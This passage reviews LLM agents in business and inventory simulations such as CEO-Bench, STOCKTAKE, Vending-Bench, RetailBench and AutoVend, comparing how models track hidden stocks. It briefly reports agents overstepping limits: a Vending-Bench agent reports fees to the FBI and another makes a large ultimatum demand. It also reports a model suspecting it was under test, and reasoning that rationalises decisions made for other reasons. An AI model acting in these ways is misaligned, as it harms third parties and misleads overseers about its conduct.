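Models that started with little cover might have added more as customers left. To test this, Bansal and colleagues measured how much each model's cover rose between day 14 and day 88 in customer-loss quarters. They then subtracted the rise in that model's normal quarters, because some models add cover over time whether or not customers leave. Claude Fable 5.1's cover rose by 13 percentage points in customer-loss quarters and by 26 in normal quarters.

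None of the 15 models with usable data showed a response that was clearly more than chance. Claude Fable 5.2 had the largest extra rise, 20 points, but its 95% interval ran from −4 to +44. With 18 runs of each kind per model, only a large and consistent response would have been distinguishable from chance. The result for Grok 4.7 is more decisive, because its cover fell slightly while its customers left.

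### Five hundred days of running a start-up

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) is a longer simulation that combines several hidden stocks. It puts an agent in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions, for 500 days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. The agent sets prices, advertising, product development, server capacity and customer support through 34 tools, and can query a database of 19 tables. Its score is the cash left at the end, and the run stops if cash falls below zero.

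Customers come from 26 groups with different budgets and standards. A customer's satisfaction depends on how far the product exceeds the quality that the customer expects at that price, a difference that is negative when the product falls short. Satisfaction has a memory:

satisfaction today = λ × satisfaction yesterday + (1 − λ) × today's difference

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly satisfaction changes. Satisfied customers raise the company's reputation a little each day, unhappy ones lower it, and cancellations lower it further. Reputation multiplies the number of new prospects that advertising brings in.

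Suppose λ is 0.9 and zero is neutral. Customer satisfaction is 1 when a decline in quality pushes the daily difference from +1 to −1. Satisfaction falls to 0.8 after one day and does not drop below zero until the seventh. Reputation therefore keeps rising for six days after customers start getting a bad deal. Customers decide whether to cancel only on their monthly billing date, so some keep paying for weeks. The agent can't observe satisfaction directly and has to infer it from cancellations, support requests and posts on a simulated social network.

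Competitors periodically raise the quality that customers expect, so a product that never changes gets worse by comparison. Every investment in quality costs money immediately but pays back later. In Claude Fable 5's best run, cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 before growing to $12.6 million.

Chen and colleagues ran each of 16 models three times. Twenty-five of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy, and only three models finished any run with more than they started with:

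| Manager | Final cash, best run | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based baseline | $15.76 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $71,000 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 of 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | bankrupt by day 59 | 3 of 3 |

Older accounts of the benchmark give much higher figures. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reported $47.15 million for Claude Fable 5 and put three models ahead of the baseline. It used the first version of the study, which Chen and colleagues replaced in July 2026. Nobody appears to have published CEO-Bench results for the newer models in the SMB Bench table, so it is unclear whether they would still lose to the baseline.

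The baseline charges fixed prices and concentrates on one group of customers. It spends $6,000 a day on improving the product for them and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising to them. It stops both only if cash falls to $100,000. Its success shows that steady spending on quality can pay for itself without clever analysis.

But the rule had two advantages over the models. Chen and colleagues chose its settings from 24 combinations, using the same random seed on which they tested the models. The rule also looks up the best advertising channel in the simulator's own table, while the agents have to work out the best channel from the results of their spending. Its lead over Claude Fable 5 is therefore weak evidence about how either of them managed a stock.

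### Customers lost by neglect or by choice

Some runs do look as if the agent neglected a hidden stock. In Claude Opus 4.7's best run, the company survived all 500 days but lost 93% of its money. In its notes from that run, the agent repeatedly chose to spend less, wait and protect its cash. Cash is a stock too, but the agent can see it every day, and can protect it for a while by letting quality and reputation run down.

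Opus 4.8 is harder to judge. In its best run, it built a large customer base early but had no customers left by the middle of the simulation. It did detect the losses. On day 231, it wrote a script that grouped customers by how long they had subscribed and estimated how many in each group would leave. Of roughly 16,000 customers due for renewal that week, about 2,300 had stayed. According to Chen and colleagues, the agent had switched from growth to harvesting, or collecting revenue from existing customers without paying to replace those who leave.

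Harvesting can be the right plan. The score counts only cash, so customers are worth nothing after day 500, just as the best plan in Hey and colleagues' fishery is to catch every remaining fish at the last decision. GPT-5.6 Sol also let its customer base run down to zero by day 420, and finished with $11.3 million. Running out of customers halfway through is probably too early, because months of possible subscriptions remain. But a model that does this may have noticed that customers were leaving and misjudged whether they were still worth keeping, or been unable to win them back.

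Forecasts measure more directly whether an agent understands delayed effects. Each simulated week, the agents had to predict their cash balance four weeks ahead. Chen and colleagues compared five models' forecasts from the first four weeks. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, all three of which went bankrupt in every run. Poor foresight may have contributed to the bankruptcies, but a company in chaos is also harder to forecast, and five models are too few to separate these effects.

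Chen and colleagues told agents to maximise their cash over 50 days instead of 500, and every model they tested still finished with less than it started with. An agent with a 50-day deadline has little reason to build up a reputation for later, so these losses probably come mostly from general difficulty in running the company rather than from long delays. However, a profit may have been hard for anyone to make in 50 days, because most revenue arrives through monthly billing, and they do not report how the baseline does over that period.

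Other changes to the simulation also point to general difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better when Chen and colleagues removed the competitor, and Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse when they ran inside commercial coding tools. Almost any manager would do better without a rival, though the first result also fits a failure to keep up with slowly rising expectations. CEO-Bench has no otherwise identical version in which customers forget bad service by the next day, so it cannot show how much of a loss came from neglecting satisfaction or reputation.

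Two more business simulations have the same limitation. In *CEO Arena* (2026), a rule-based manager ranked fourth against eight language model agents. It never went bankrupt in 24 runs but still lost about $47,000 on average, so even a solvent manager struggles to profit in that market. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), the best of 18 models finished with 1,264 times as much as the worst, and 10 of 90 runs ended in insolvency. The four models that became insolvent also lost more than half of their peak assets. Those losses could have built up slowly without being noticed, or come from one very bad purchase. Telling these apart would require matched runs and replays like those Bansal and colleagues used.

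## Noticing a problem and acting on it

An importer's shelves can be empty because the manager didn't notice that the port was congested, or because the manager noticed but ordered badly. Both mistakes lose the same sales, so we can't tell from a poor final score which one the manager made. The difference matters because it determines whether the manager needs help reading the situation or choosing an order.

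Comparing an agent with a rule that knows things the agent can't doesn't settle whether the agent managed badly. Suppose that an agent spends $8,500 and a rule that sees every hidden condition spends $6,000. If the best possible manager with the agent's dashboard would have spent $7,500, then $1,500 of the $2,500 gap comes from not seeing the hidden conditions, and only $1,000 comes from the agent's mistakes. *RetailBench* (2026), in which agents run a simulated supermarket for 180 days, compares them with a rule that has information they lack. Even the strongest models did much worse than the rule, but the comparison cannot show how much of the gap a better manager with the agents' information could have closed.

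A good result also doesn't prove that a model understood the problem. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) asked models to find a hidden fault in simulated networks of 20 genes and then restore the networks to health. Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 networks in one set but identified the fault in only 55% of them. This is possible because changing a different gene can compensate for a fault without correcting it.

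### Twenty-six weeks of orders

Deb and Krishnan designed STOCKTAKE to measure diagnosis and decisions separately. Each week the agent reads a dashboard, chooses what to order, and explains the order in writing. Sea freight costs about $4 a unit and takes three weeks. Air freight costs $15 a unit and arrives the next week, but is limited to 20 units. Each unit of demand that the importer can't meet costs $20, and each unit in stock or in transit costs $1 a week. An agent that notices a problem early can therefore guard against shortages at low cost.

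The agent has to infer six hidden conditions from imperfect signs:

| Hidden condition | What the agent sees | Why it is hard to read |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Weekly sales and a forecast | Both are noisy, and a brief promotion starts like a seasonal rise |
| Supplier's health | A punctuality scorecard | It looks one grade better than the truth |
| Freight market | A price index and an outlook | Both are noisy |
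| Port | Days that ships wait for a berth | Early congestion looks much like ordinary variation |
| Quality | Accept, marginal or reject | The inspection is noisy |
| Canal | Number of ships passing | A false alarm looks the same as the first week of a closure |

The agent's actions don't affect these conditions, so Deb and Krishnan can fix all 26 weeks of events in advance and test every agent and reference policy on the same ones. Of the 50 sequences they chose, 12 contain short, separate problems, 15 combine weeks of port congestion with rising demand, and 23 have three or more problems at once. They discarded sequences in which paying attention to the signs made little difference to the cost, so attention probably matters more in the benchmark than it would in an ordinary half-year.

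The informed reference policy uses the same dashboard as the agent and updates its probabilities each week by Bayes' rule. For example, a sudden drop in the number of ships using the canal could be a real closure or a false alarm. In the simulator, a period of tension has a 50% chance each week of becoming a real closure and a 20% chance of producing a false alarm. After the first week of low traffic, the probability of a real closure is therefore 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or 71%. If traffic is still low a week later, the closure is real.

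The skill score is 0 for the base-stock policy, which ignores all the signs, and 1 for the informed policy. The Claude Sonnet 5 run described at the start of the report scored 0.26. An agent that spends more than the base-stock policy scores below 0. An agent can also score above 1, because the informed policy's decisions are the best on average but not in every case.

### Equal diagnosis, unequal results

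In July 2026, Deb and Krishnan ran four models once on each sequence. They used another model, GPT-5 mini, to list the conditions that the agent described as current problems in each week's explanation. The last two columns below cover weeks with at least one real problem and give the share of those weeks in which the importer ran short.

| Model | Problems noticed | Average skill | Median skill | Cheaper than base-stock policy | Ran short, problem named | Ran short, problem not named |
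|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 0.65 | 42 of 50 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 0.45 | 40 of 50 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | −0.08 | 21 of 50 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 0.15 | 28 of 50 | 26% | 11% |

All four models noticed most problems, usually in the week they began. Grok and DeepSeek, which had the worst average skill, noticed them slightly faster than the other two, so differences in noticing can't explain the differences in cost. DeepSeek beat the base-stock policy in more than half of its runs, but some very bad runs made its average skill negative. Grok lost to the policy in most runs.

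The detection scoring is lenient, however, because it doesn't penalize false alarms. An agent that flagged all six conditions every week would be credited with noticing every problem immediately.

Deb and Krishnan also calculate a knowing-doing rate, the share of correctly diagnosed problem weeks in which the importer still ran short. It was highest in the sequences with long port congestion, at 34% to 43%, compared with 7% to 24% in those with short, separate problems. As the last two columns of the table show, every model ran short more often when it had named a problem than when it had missed one, so the rate is not the share of diagnoses that the agents failed to act on. The pattern probably arises because severe problems are both easier to notice and more likely to cause shortages.

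Some of the shortages were also already unavoidable when the agent named the problem, because air freight arrives a week after it is ordered and sea freight takes at least three weeks. The rate also doesn't show whether an agent avoided shortages by overspending. Grok ran short least often in the weeks when it diagnosed a problem, but its costs were usually higher than those of a rule that involved no diagnosis.

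### Ordering nothing and ordering too much

Deb and Krishnan describe two runs in which the agent diagnosed the problem correctly and still did badly. The first is the Claude Sonnet 5 run that scored 0.26. The port was congested from week 17 to week 24, and demand rose from week 20. In week 16, Sonnet noticed the growing queue and skipped its sea order to wait for conditions to ease. By week 22 it had been out of stock for two weeks and 104 units were in transit, many of them stuck behind the congestion. Sonnet called this "roughly 4–5 weeks of cover" and ordered nothing. It ended each of weeks 21 to 24 with no stock, which cost $660 to $823 a week.

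Sonnet made the mistake of counting every unit on the way, including those that could not reach the shelf, which is the opposite of neglecting the supply line. Deb and Krishnan contrast this with the informed policy, which kept placing modest orders that arrived once the port cleared.

Sonnet's reasoning about cover in week 22 was wrong, but its decision not to order more by sea was probably right. A sea order placed then could not have arrived before week 25, and the simulation ended in week 26. Average demand was about 30 units a week by then, so the importer would need only about 60 in the two weeks left after the port cleared, and 104 were already on the way. Flying in 20 units a week would have saved only $100 a week, because each unit cost $15 and avoided a $20 loss, so the costlier mistakes must have come before week 22.

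DeepSeek made the opposite mistake in a run where the canal closed for only two weeks. It identified the closure correctly, fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew in some goods and ordered another 80 units when 117 were already in transit. The 197 units would cover nearly ten weeks of normal demand. Some extra stock was reasonable, because the closure could delay ships by weeks. But by the time DeepSeek recognised in week 6 that the canal was reopening, it had committed to most of the spending. It finished with a skill score of −1.45.

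Sonnet also overspent in other runs. Its costs were higher than the base-stock policy's in nine of the runs with a valid score, and in each of those it spent more on air freight than the entire difference. About nine in ten of its air orders in those runs coincided with a real disruption, so it was mostly responding too strongly to real problems. The same model can therefore underreact or overreact in different runs.

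GPT-5.4 tended to do less. In 87% of the sequences with a spike in freight prices, it never fixed its freight rate. In 63% of the sequences with serious quality problems, it never paid to inspect a delivery. It named these problems in its explanations, so Deb and Krishnan count this as a failure to act.

Some of this restraint was sensible. When quality is at its worst, 6% of the goods are defective, or 1.2 units in a delivery of 20. An inspection costs $40 and recovers about 70% of the defective units, or 0.84 units. Each recovered unit saves $15 of repair work and at most $20 for a missed sale, so the inspection returns no more than about $29. It can pay for itself only on deliveries of at least 28 units. Fixing the freight rate is free, but doing so after prices have spiked locks in the high price. GPT-5.4 had the best average skill of the four models, which suggests that these omissions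 were not expensive.

Failing to act on a diagnosis is a mistake only if acting on it would have left the agent better off. Bansal and colleagues provide better evidence on this point. They replayed cases in which a buyer had written that it needed more stock, and found that ordering it would have raised profits.

### What the explanations leave out

Deb and Krishnan conclude that the agents fail mainly at choosing actions. They point out that an agent may know more than it writes, in which case the models diagnose problems even better than their scores indicate. But an agent can also name a problem and understand it poorly. GPT-5 mini's labels record that an agent mentioned the port, but not how long the agent expected the congestion to last or how much stock it expected to receive in the meantime.

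The informed policy had an advantage here because it included the true odds. Congestion had an 85% chance of continuing from one week to the next, up to a limit of eight weeks. Without those odds, Sonnet could not tell how unrealistic it was to hope in week 16 that conditions would soon ease.

Gogleva and colleagues found a related weakness in tests on their gene networks, where models had trouble predicting what a fault would cause. They gave seven models complete records of earlier experiments and asked which of two faults was present. The models chose correctly 88% to 100% of the time when the record included the result expected from each fault, but only 51% to 74% of the time when they had to work out those results themselves. Similarly, knowing that the port is congested helps an importer only if the importer can predict what will be on the shelf three weeks later. Some apparent failures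 to act may be failures to make that prediction.

The explanations may also not be the real reasons for the orders. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity to predict whether it would use a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. When altering that activity changed the decision, the model often justified the new decision in its reasoning instead of resisting it. An explanation written along with an order could similarly justify a choice the model had already made.

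The reliability of the grading is less of a worry. A second model given the same explanations agreed with GPT-5 mini on the real problems named in 89% of weeks. The single run per model and sequence is more of a concern, given how much other researchers' identical supply-chain runs differed. Averaging over 49 sequences makes the large differences between models fairly credible, but a rerun of the port or canal case could turn out quite differently. (Deb and Krishnan left one sequence out of the averages because the base-stock policy beat the informed policy on it.)

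### Smaller tasks with known answers

Other researchers have studied the knowing-doing gap in tasks simple enough that the right action is known. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 27B a set of buttons with unknown average rewards. They asked it to follow a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to the average reward of rarely pressed buttons, so that the model tries every button before settling on one. The model identified the right button in 87% of its written calculations. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time.

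This gap between calculation and action is very clear but narrow. When Schmied and colleagues had the model try every button at the start, it performed almost as well as the algorithm. Its main problem was that it tried too few unknown options, whereas the failure at the blocked port had a different cause. The model is also small and dates from 2024.

Some researchers use probes, simple statistical predictors trained on a model's internal activity, to avoid relying on the model's explanations. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three models play repeated games against an opponent with fixed habits. A probe estimated those habits from the model's internal activity just before each move. In about 95% of games, the best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play.

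However, the probe may have partly inferred the opponent's habits itself, since a similar predictor that saw only the record of the opponent's moves estimated them almost as well. But the models also failed to make the best use of the beliefs they stated in words, which can be measured without a probe. The test was also harsh because the models had to answer with one letter and no reasoning. When Sobotka and colleagues put the probe's estimate in the prompt, the models played differently but did not consistently earn more.

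*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, by Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), examines both unnecessary tool use and failure to use a tool when needed. A model counted as needing a tool for a question if it failed at least once in ten attempts without one. By this standard, four small models made the wrong choice about using a calculator on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems. Qwen3-8B used it unnecessarily on 38.2% of problems and failed to use it when needed on only 3.5%. Llama-3.2-3B used it unnecessarily on 15.0% and failed to use it when needed on 39.0%.

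In the two models that Cheng and colleagues traced in detail, a probe usually indicated correctly whether the model needed the tool, even when the model chose wrongly. Using the probe to decide instead reduced wrong choices by 35% to 77% across arithmetic and factual questions. The models therefore contained usable information that they did not always act on. These percentages do not measure how much harm the wrong choices did, since an unnecessary calculation does little harm if it is free.

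Reasoning before acting seems to narrow the gap. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b as it looked for a key and a door in a small maze. They divided the value lost through its moves into two parts:

value lost = loss from not taking the best action given its beliefs + loss from not knowing the true position

Reasoning reduced the first part from 0.467 to 0.268, while the second rose from 0.214 to 0.314, so the model's moves became more consistent with its estimated beliefs even though those beliefs became less precise. The exact division is uncertain because it depends on a statistical model of the agent's preferences that predicted only 45% of its moves after reasoning. Okcu and colleagues also caution that their measures do not identify the cause of any particular failure.

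Evidence from more capable models is more favourable. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models the same underlying question in 16 ways, some calling for a probability and others for a decision. The questions concerned screening for kidney disease, a game of hidden identities and the results of social science experiments. For the most capable models, a single estimated belief per case predicted the answers well, and their stated probabilities measured that belief fairly well. Weaker models were less consistent.

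This result weakens the case for a general gap between models' beliefs and their actions. It doesn't rule out problems over 26 weeks, because each decision in Smolin and Wilder's study stood alone. The models didn't have to deal with the effects of an earlier order or work out when a delayed one would arrive.

### Why this is not the human error

People who fail at stock-flow problems make an error of inference. The students in the department store experiments saw people entering and leaving and drew the wrong conclusion about how many were inside. STOCKTAKE does not test this skill, because its dashboard shows the stock on hand, the total on order and the sum of the two every week. The agent never has to work out the current stock from its flows. The hidden conditions affect how fast the stock will fill and drain.

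An agent's performance in STOCKTAKE therefore doesn't show how well it would answer the questions about the department store. Deb and Krishnan tested no people, so their results also can't show whether the gap between diagnosis and action is larger in models than in people. People have trouble with control too. In Strohhecker's production game, how well people understood accumulation only weakly predicted how well they managed.

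The blocked port case most closely resembles the human error. In week 22, Sonnet had no stock and 104 units on the way. If nothing arrived until week 25 and customers wanted 30 units a week, the importer would miss 90 sales over three weeks, even though stock and supply line still totalled 104. Sonnet may have failed to project the stock week by week, which would be an error in inferring future stock. Or it may have foreseen the shortage but had no good remedy left. Its explanation doesn't show which happened, but a forecast of the stock on the shelf for each of the next few weeks, written alongside every order, would have.

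## Keeping to a policy over hundreds of decisions

The importer in STOCKTAKE places 26 orders, but running a shop for half a year takes hundreds of decisions, and an agent may lose track of its job along the way. If that is why agents run out of goods or customers, the problem has little to do with stocks, because such an agent would handle prices or e-mails just as badly.

Occasional lapses are not enough to lose a stock, though. Suppose the manager of the lake follows the 20% rule but forgets it every second year and takes 110 tonnes instead. The stock settles into a cycle between about 436 and 448 tonnes, because following the rule one year makes up for the lapse the year before. Incoherence can explain a lost stock only if it lasts, or if it pushes the agent in the same direction more often than the agent corrects it.

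### Breakdowns at a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) contains the best-known reports of agents getting stuck. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, which tests AI agents. Their agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine, paying a fee of $2 a day. It finds suppliers, orders by e-mail, has goods moved from storage to the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages. The agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of its history, but it can save notes. The score is the agent's net worth, which is its cash plus unsold goods valued at their purchase price.

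Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, and o3-mini averaged $907. The one person who tried the task made $844. Sonnet's results varied widely, and in one run it never managed to stock the machine.

Many breakdowns began with a mistake about the supply line. The supplier confirmed a delivery date, and the agent tried to stock the goods that morning, although they might not arrive until later in the day. A person would have checked again in the afternoon. In its shortest run, Sonnet searched for a support team that did not exist and declared the business closed. When the simulator kept charging the daily fee, Sonnet reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku looked in its storage once, before the goods arrived, concluded that the supplier had cheated it, and eventually demanded $30,926.50 at one second's notice.

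These agents misjudged a stock, but waiting a few hours would have corrected the error. Most of the loss came from what they did next, which is better evidence of incoherence than of neglect.

Sonnet's best run had a less dramatic fault. The agent tracked the units left, average daily sales and weekend peaks, but when the machine ran low it ordered new goods instead of restocking from storage, so storage filled up. The run still had the highest net worth, because the score counted those goods at cost. It finished with no more than $500 in cash, as did eight of the other nine runs by Sonnet and o3-mini.

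### Whether a full context caused the breakdowns

Backlund and Petersson tested whether agents broke down because their context had filled up. For nine models, they compared the average day when sales stopped with the average day when the context became full. Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its context filled, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before. The correlation between the two days was only 0.167, so they concluded that growing input could not be the sole cause.

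That correlation depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro. Without it, the correlation across the other eight models is 0.81. This higher figure doesn't prove the opposite, though, because the two dates would tend to move together anyway. A model that uses more messages a day takes fewer days both to fill its context and to reach the 2,000-message limit.

Other results support the conclusion better. Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Pro typically stopped selling before any of their history had dropped out of their context. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a larger context than with a smaller one.

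But forgetting may still cause breakdowns that come after the context is full, because each new message then pushes out an old one and the agent loses more of its history each day. The comparison of dates is evidence against long input as the sole cause, but not against lost information as a cause.

### A year without a breakdown

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lasts a simulated year. It adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and demands for refunds, gives agents better tools for notes and reminders, and counts only the money in the bank at the end. The scores below combine its leaderboard with Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), from September:

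| Model | Average final balance (rounded) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 |

In 2025, every model stopped selling, on average, before its runs ended. The best current models use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of getting worse, so breakdown is a much weaker explanation for their mistakes.

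The leading models still earn much less than they could. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year, roughly four times Astra's result. According to Andon Labs, the leading models do well partly because they get good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), says that Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th. It ran the business coherently but too cautiously, bargaining weakly and placing only small orders, which did not qualify for wholesale prices. It also suspected it was being tested, and recalled details of the simulation from the original paper.

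A high score on this benchmark is also limited evidence of good stock management. Andon Labs lists the day of the week, season, weather and price among the things that drive sales, but not past shortages. So a machine that stood empty last week may lose no customers this week, unlike the wholesaler in SMB Bench.

Agents have made worse mistakes with real money. Futurism describes a kiosk in a newspaper's offices where an agent with $1,000 bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. These few conspicuous purchases have little in common with a slow decline that nobody notices.

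### Half a year in a supermarket

A supermarket has many stocks to watch at once. In *RetailBench*, the agent chooses from 96 products with five suppliers each, and can display 40 products at a time. It starts with 30,000 in cash and pays 600 a day in rent, so a store that bought and sold nothing could pay its rent for 50 days. The table gives the run that survived longest for each of seven models, with a reference policy that can read data hidden from the agents:

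| Manager | Days survived | Final net worth | Units sold | Days with a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 180 | 131,510 | 267,998 | 122 |
| GPT-5.5 | 180 | 24,351 | 136,405 | 137 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 180 | 10,121 | 164,417 | 116 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 130 | 792 | 86,214 | 62 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73 | −398 | 23,521 | 52 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 71 | 1,183 | 35,622 | 48 |
| GLM-5.1 | 60 | −2,134 | 7,016 | 14 |
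| Grok-4.3 | 58 | 828 | 11,305 | 24 |

In their best runs, four of the seven models lasted only 8 to 23 days longer than the starting cash would have covered the rent. The last column is a poor measure of stock control because it counts any day when at least one product ran short. By that measure, GLM-5.1, which failed after 60 days, scores better than the reference policy.

(RetailBench appeared as two preprints, in March and June 2026. A July revision of the first has the same title and results as the second, so they are one study and not a replication.)

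The study traces the poor results to three patterns, one of which is acting on incomplete evidence. GPT-5.5 had checked all the important information before 97% of its orders and price changes, while Grok-4.3 never had.

Another problem is that agents fail to turn evidence into good actions. Across all runs, they chose the cheapest supplier 56% of the time and the highest-quality one 22% of the time. Poor goods lead to returns and bad reviews, which reduce later demand. This pattern fits the claim that agents favour a visible flow (today's purchase cost) over a slowly changing stock (the store's reputation), although the best quality is not always worth its price.

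The third pattern is that the models lacked a consistent long-term policy. They dealt with 1 to 8 products a day, compared with 38 for the reference policy, and missed 33% to 88% of the products that were selling best or had run out that day. After acting on a product, DeepSeek acted on it again within a week 73% of the time, compared with 44% for GPT-5.5 and 99% for the reference policy.

Two details make this look less like a loss of coherence. DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 were slow, but they eventually attended to nearly every shortage, return and expired product, leaving 0.3% and 0.4% of them without later attention, about the same as the reference policy. An agent that takes eight products a day in turn needs five days to cover 40 products, so one that sells out just after its turn may stay out of stock for nearly five days before the agent even reorders it.

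The attention figures are also averages over a whole run, so they cannot show whether attention narrowed over the months. An agent that looked at eight products a day throughout the run would be consistently following a bad policy.

### Twenty vending machines and one warehouse

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairer reference policy and more detailed cases. One agent runs 20 vending machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan and a catalogue of 1,372 products. Orders usually take three days to reach a shared warehouse, where each unit costs 0.03 yuan a day to store. Moving goods to a machine requires a visit, which costs 35 yuan. Goods expire 30 or 90 days after they reach the warehouse.

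The reference policy sets stock targets from the past 30 days of demand and counts goods on order, using only information that the agents can also get. Each model ran three times:

| Manager | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Goods wasted | Profit lost through pricing (yuan per machine per day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 0.60% | 30.18 |
| Reference policy | 211 | 0.17% | 4.32 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 0.27% | 2.45 |
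| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 1.85% | 4.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 0.16% | 1.32 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 0.60% | 3.29 |

All 15 model runs finished with more than they started with, so none ended in the kind of ruin seen in 2025. GPT-6.1 Sol was the only model to beat the reference policy, and it did so in every run.

The clearest case of a neglected stock is one that grew during a Kimi K3 run. Between days 136 and 169, the agent placed the same order for 21 products six times, although some of them had no recorded sales in that period. When the agent ordered another 80 units of one unsold product, the warehouse already held 2,158 unexpired units of it, enough to fill more than ten machines.

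That last order lowered the score only slightly. AutoVend counts unexpired goods at cost, and the 80 units would not expire before the run ended, so the only loss was the storage fee. The existing pile of 2,158 units was much more expensive to store, at about 65 yuan a day. That is more than a fifth of the 286 yuan a day that Kimi K3's runs gained on average. The agent could easily have overlooked this expense, because its daily report gave only warehouse totals and it had to request the stock of each product.

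On day 170 of another Kimi run, the agent relied on the warehouse's total of 4,701 units and tried to send goods to seven sites. The simulator rejected all 49 transfers because the warehouse did not have enough of the specific products the agent wanted to send.

DeepSeek made the opposite mistake at a campus machine, which it visited too often. It visited on days 125 and 126, and the machine earned 5 yuan in between. The second visit cost 35 yuan and added four units. Shi and colleagues present these cases as illustrations and do not measure how common they are.

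In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly in days 136–165 than in days 16–45. Fading coherence could explain this, though several models improved at particular jobs, such as pricing or avoiding waste. DeepSeek's gross profit rose, but higher warehouse and visit costs cancelled most of the gain. The agent was selling more while its commitments grew, which is closer to a neglected stock than to a breakdown. Holidays and the weather also changed between the two periods, so the comparison can't establish a cause.

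### What could keep an agent on the wrong course

Kimi K3's six identical orders look like self-imitation, a bias towards actions that occur often in a model's context. Schmied and colleagues found this bias, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose connect it to failures in the potato field and the other BioBlue tasks, which often appeared after tens of sensible steps, when the context was far from full. The repeated orders don't prove that Kimi has this bias, though. Kimi could have copied its order from its notebook, and many human managers keep a standard order to save time.

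In SMB Bench, each day starts a new conversation, so the agent does not automatically see a long run of its own earlier actions. Many models still left their customers exposed for weeks. Copying their own earlier actions from the conversation therefore can't be the only reason agents neglect stocks, although they could still copy earlier decisions from their notes and order records.

Lost information would explain a different kind of repetition, in which an agent corrects a mistake and later makes it again. On day 163 of one AutoVend run, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four sites when the warehouse held only three units. It then sent the three units to one site, but attempted the same four transfers again on day 168. Gemini 4 Argon's poor results in SMB Bench when it failed to save notes also support this explanation.

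Compaction can also lose information, but this need not ruin a long task. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov et al., 2026) describes an agent that spent ten days reproducing a published machine learning result. It continued through 47 context resets by reading its current state back from files. This was a single project, and a person was available once a day to answer questions.

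The explanation with the most direct support, at least in RetailBench, is that agents attend to only a few products. This narrow attention may also make a general lack of effort look like a specific neglect of stocks, because agents receive sales figures automatically in daily reports but often have to request the stock of each product. An agent that makes few requests will therefore know its flows better than its stocks.

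In AutoVend, Kimi K3 made an average of 517 tool calls per run. That is fewer than three a day for 20 machines, including the call that closed the day. GPT-6.1 Sol made 3,950. But more calls did not always help, and GLM-5.3-Flash earned more with 670 than DeepSeek did with 2,118.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose propose that agents drift towards a single objective. They argue that their models didn't simply become incoherent, because the failures followed patterns, such as eating more and more of one food while ignoring its target. But they acknowledge that this escalation may be a form of self-imitation, and results from two small 2024 models aren't enough to show which explanation is right. RetailBench's agents favoured cheap suppliers, but there is no evidence that this preference grew over time.

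### Long tasks without a finish line

Current models can stay on a long task. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software. The figure was about one hour in March 2025, a month after Vending-Bench appeared.

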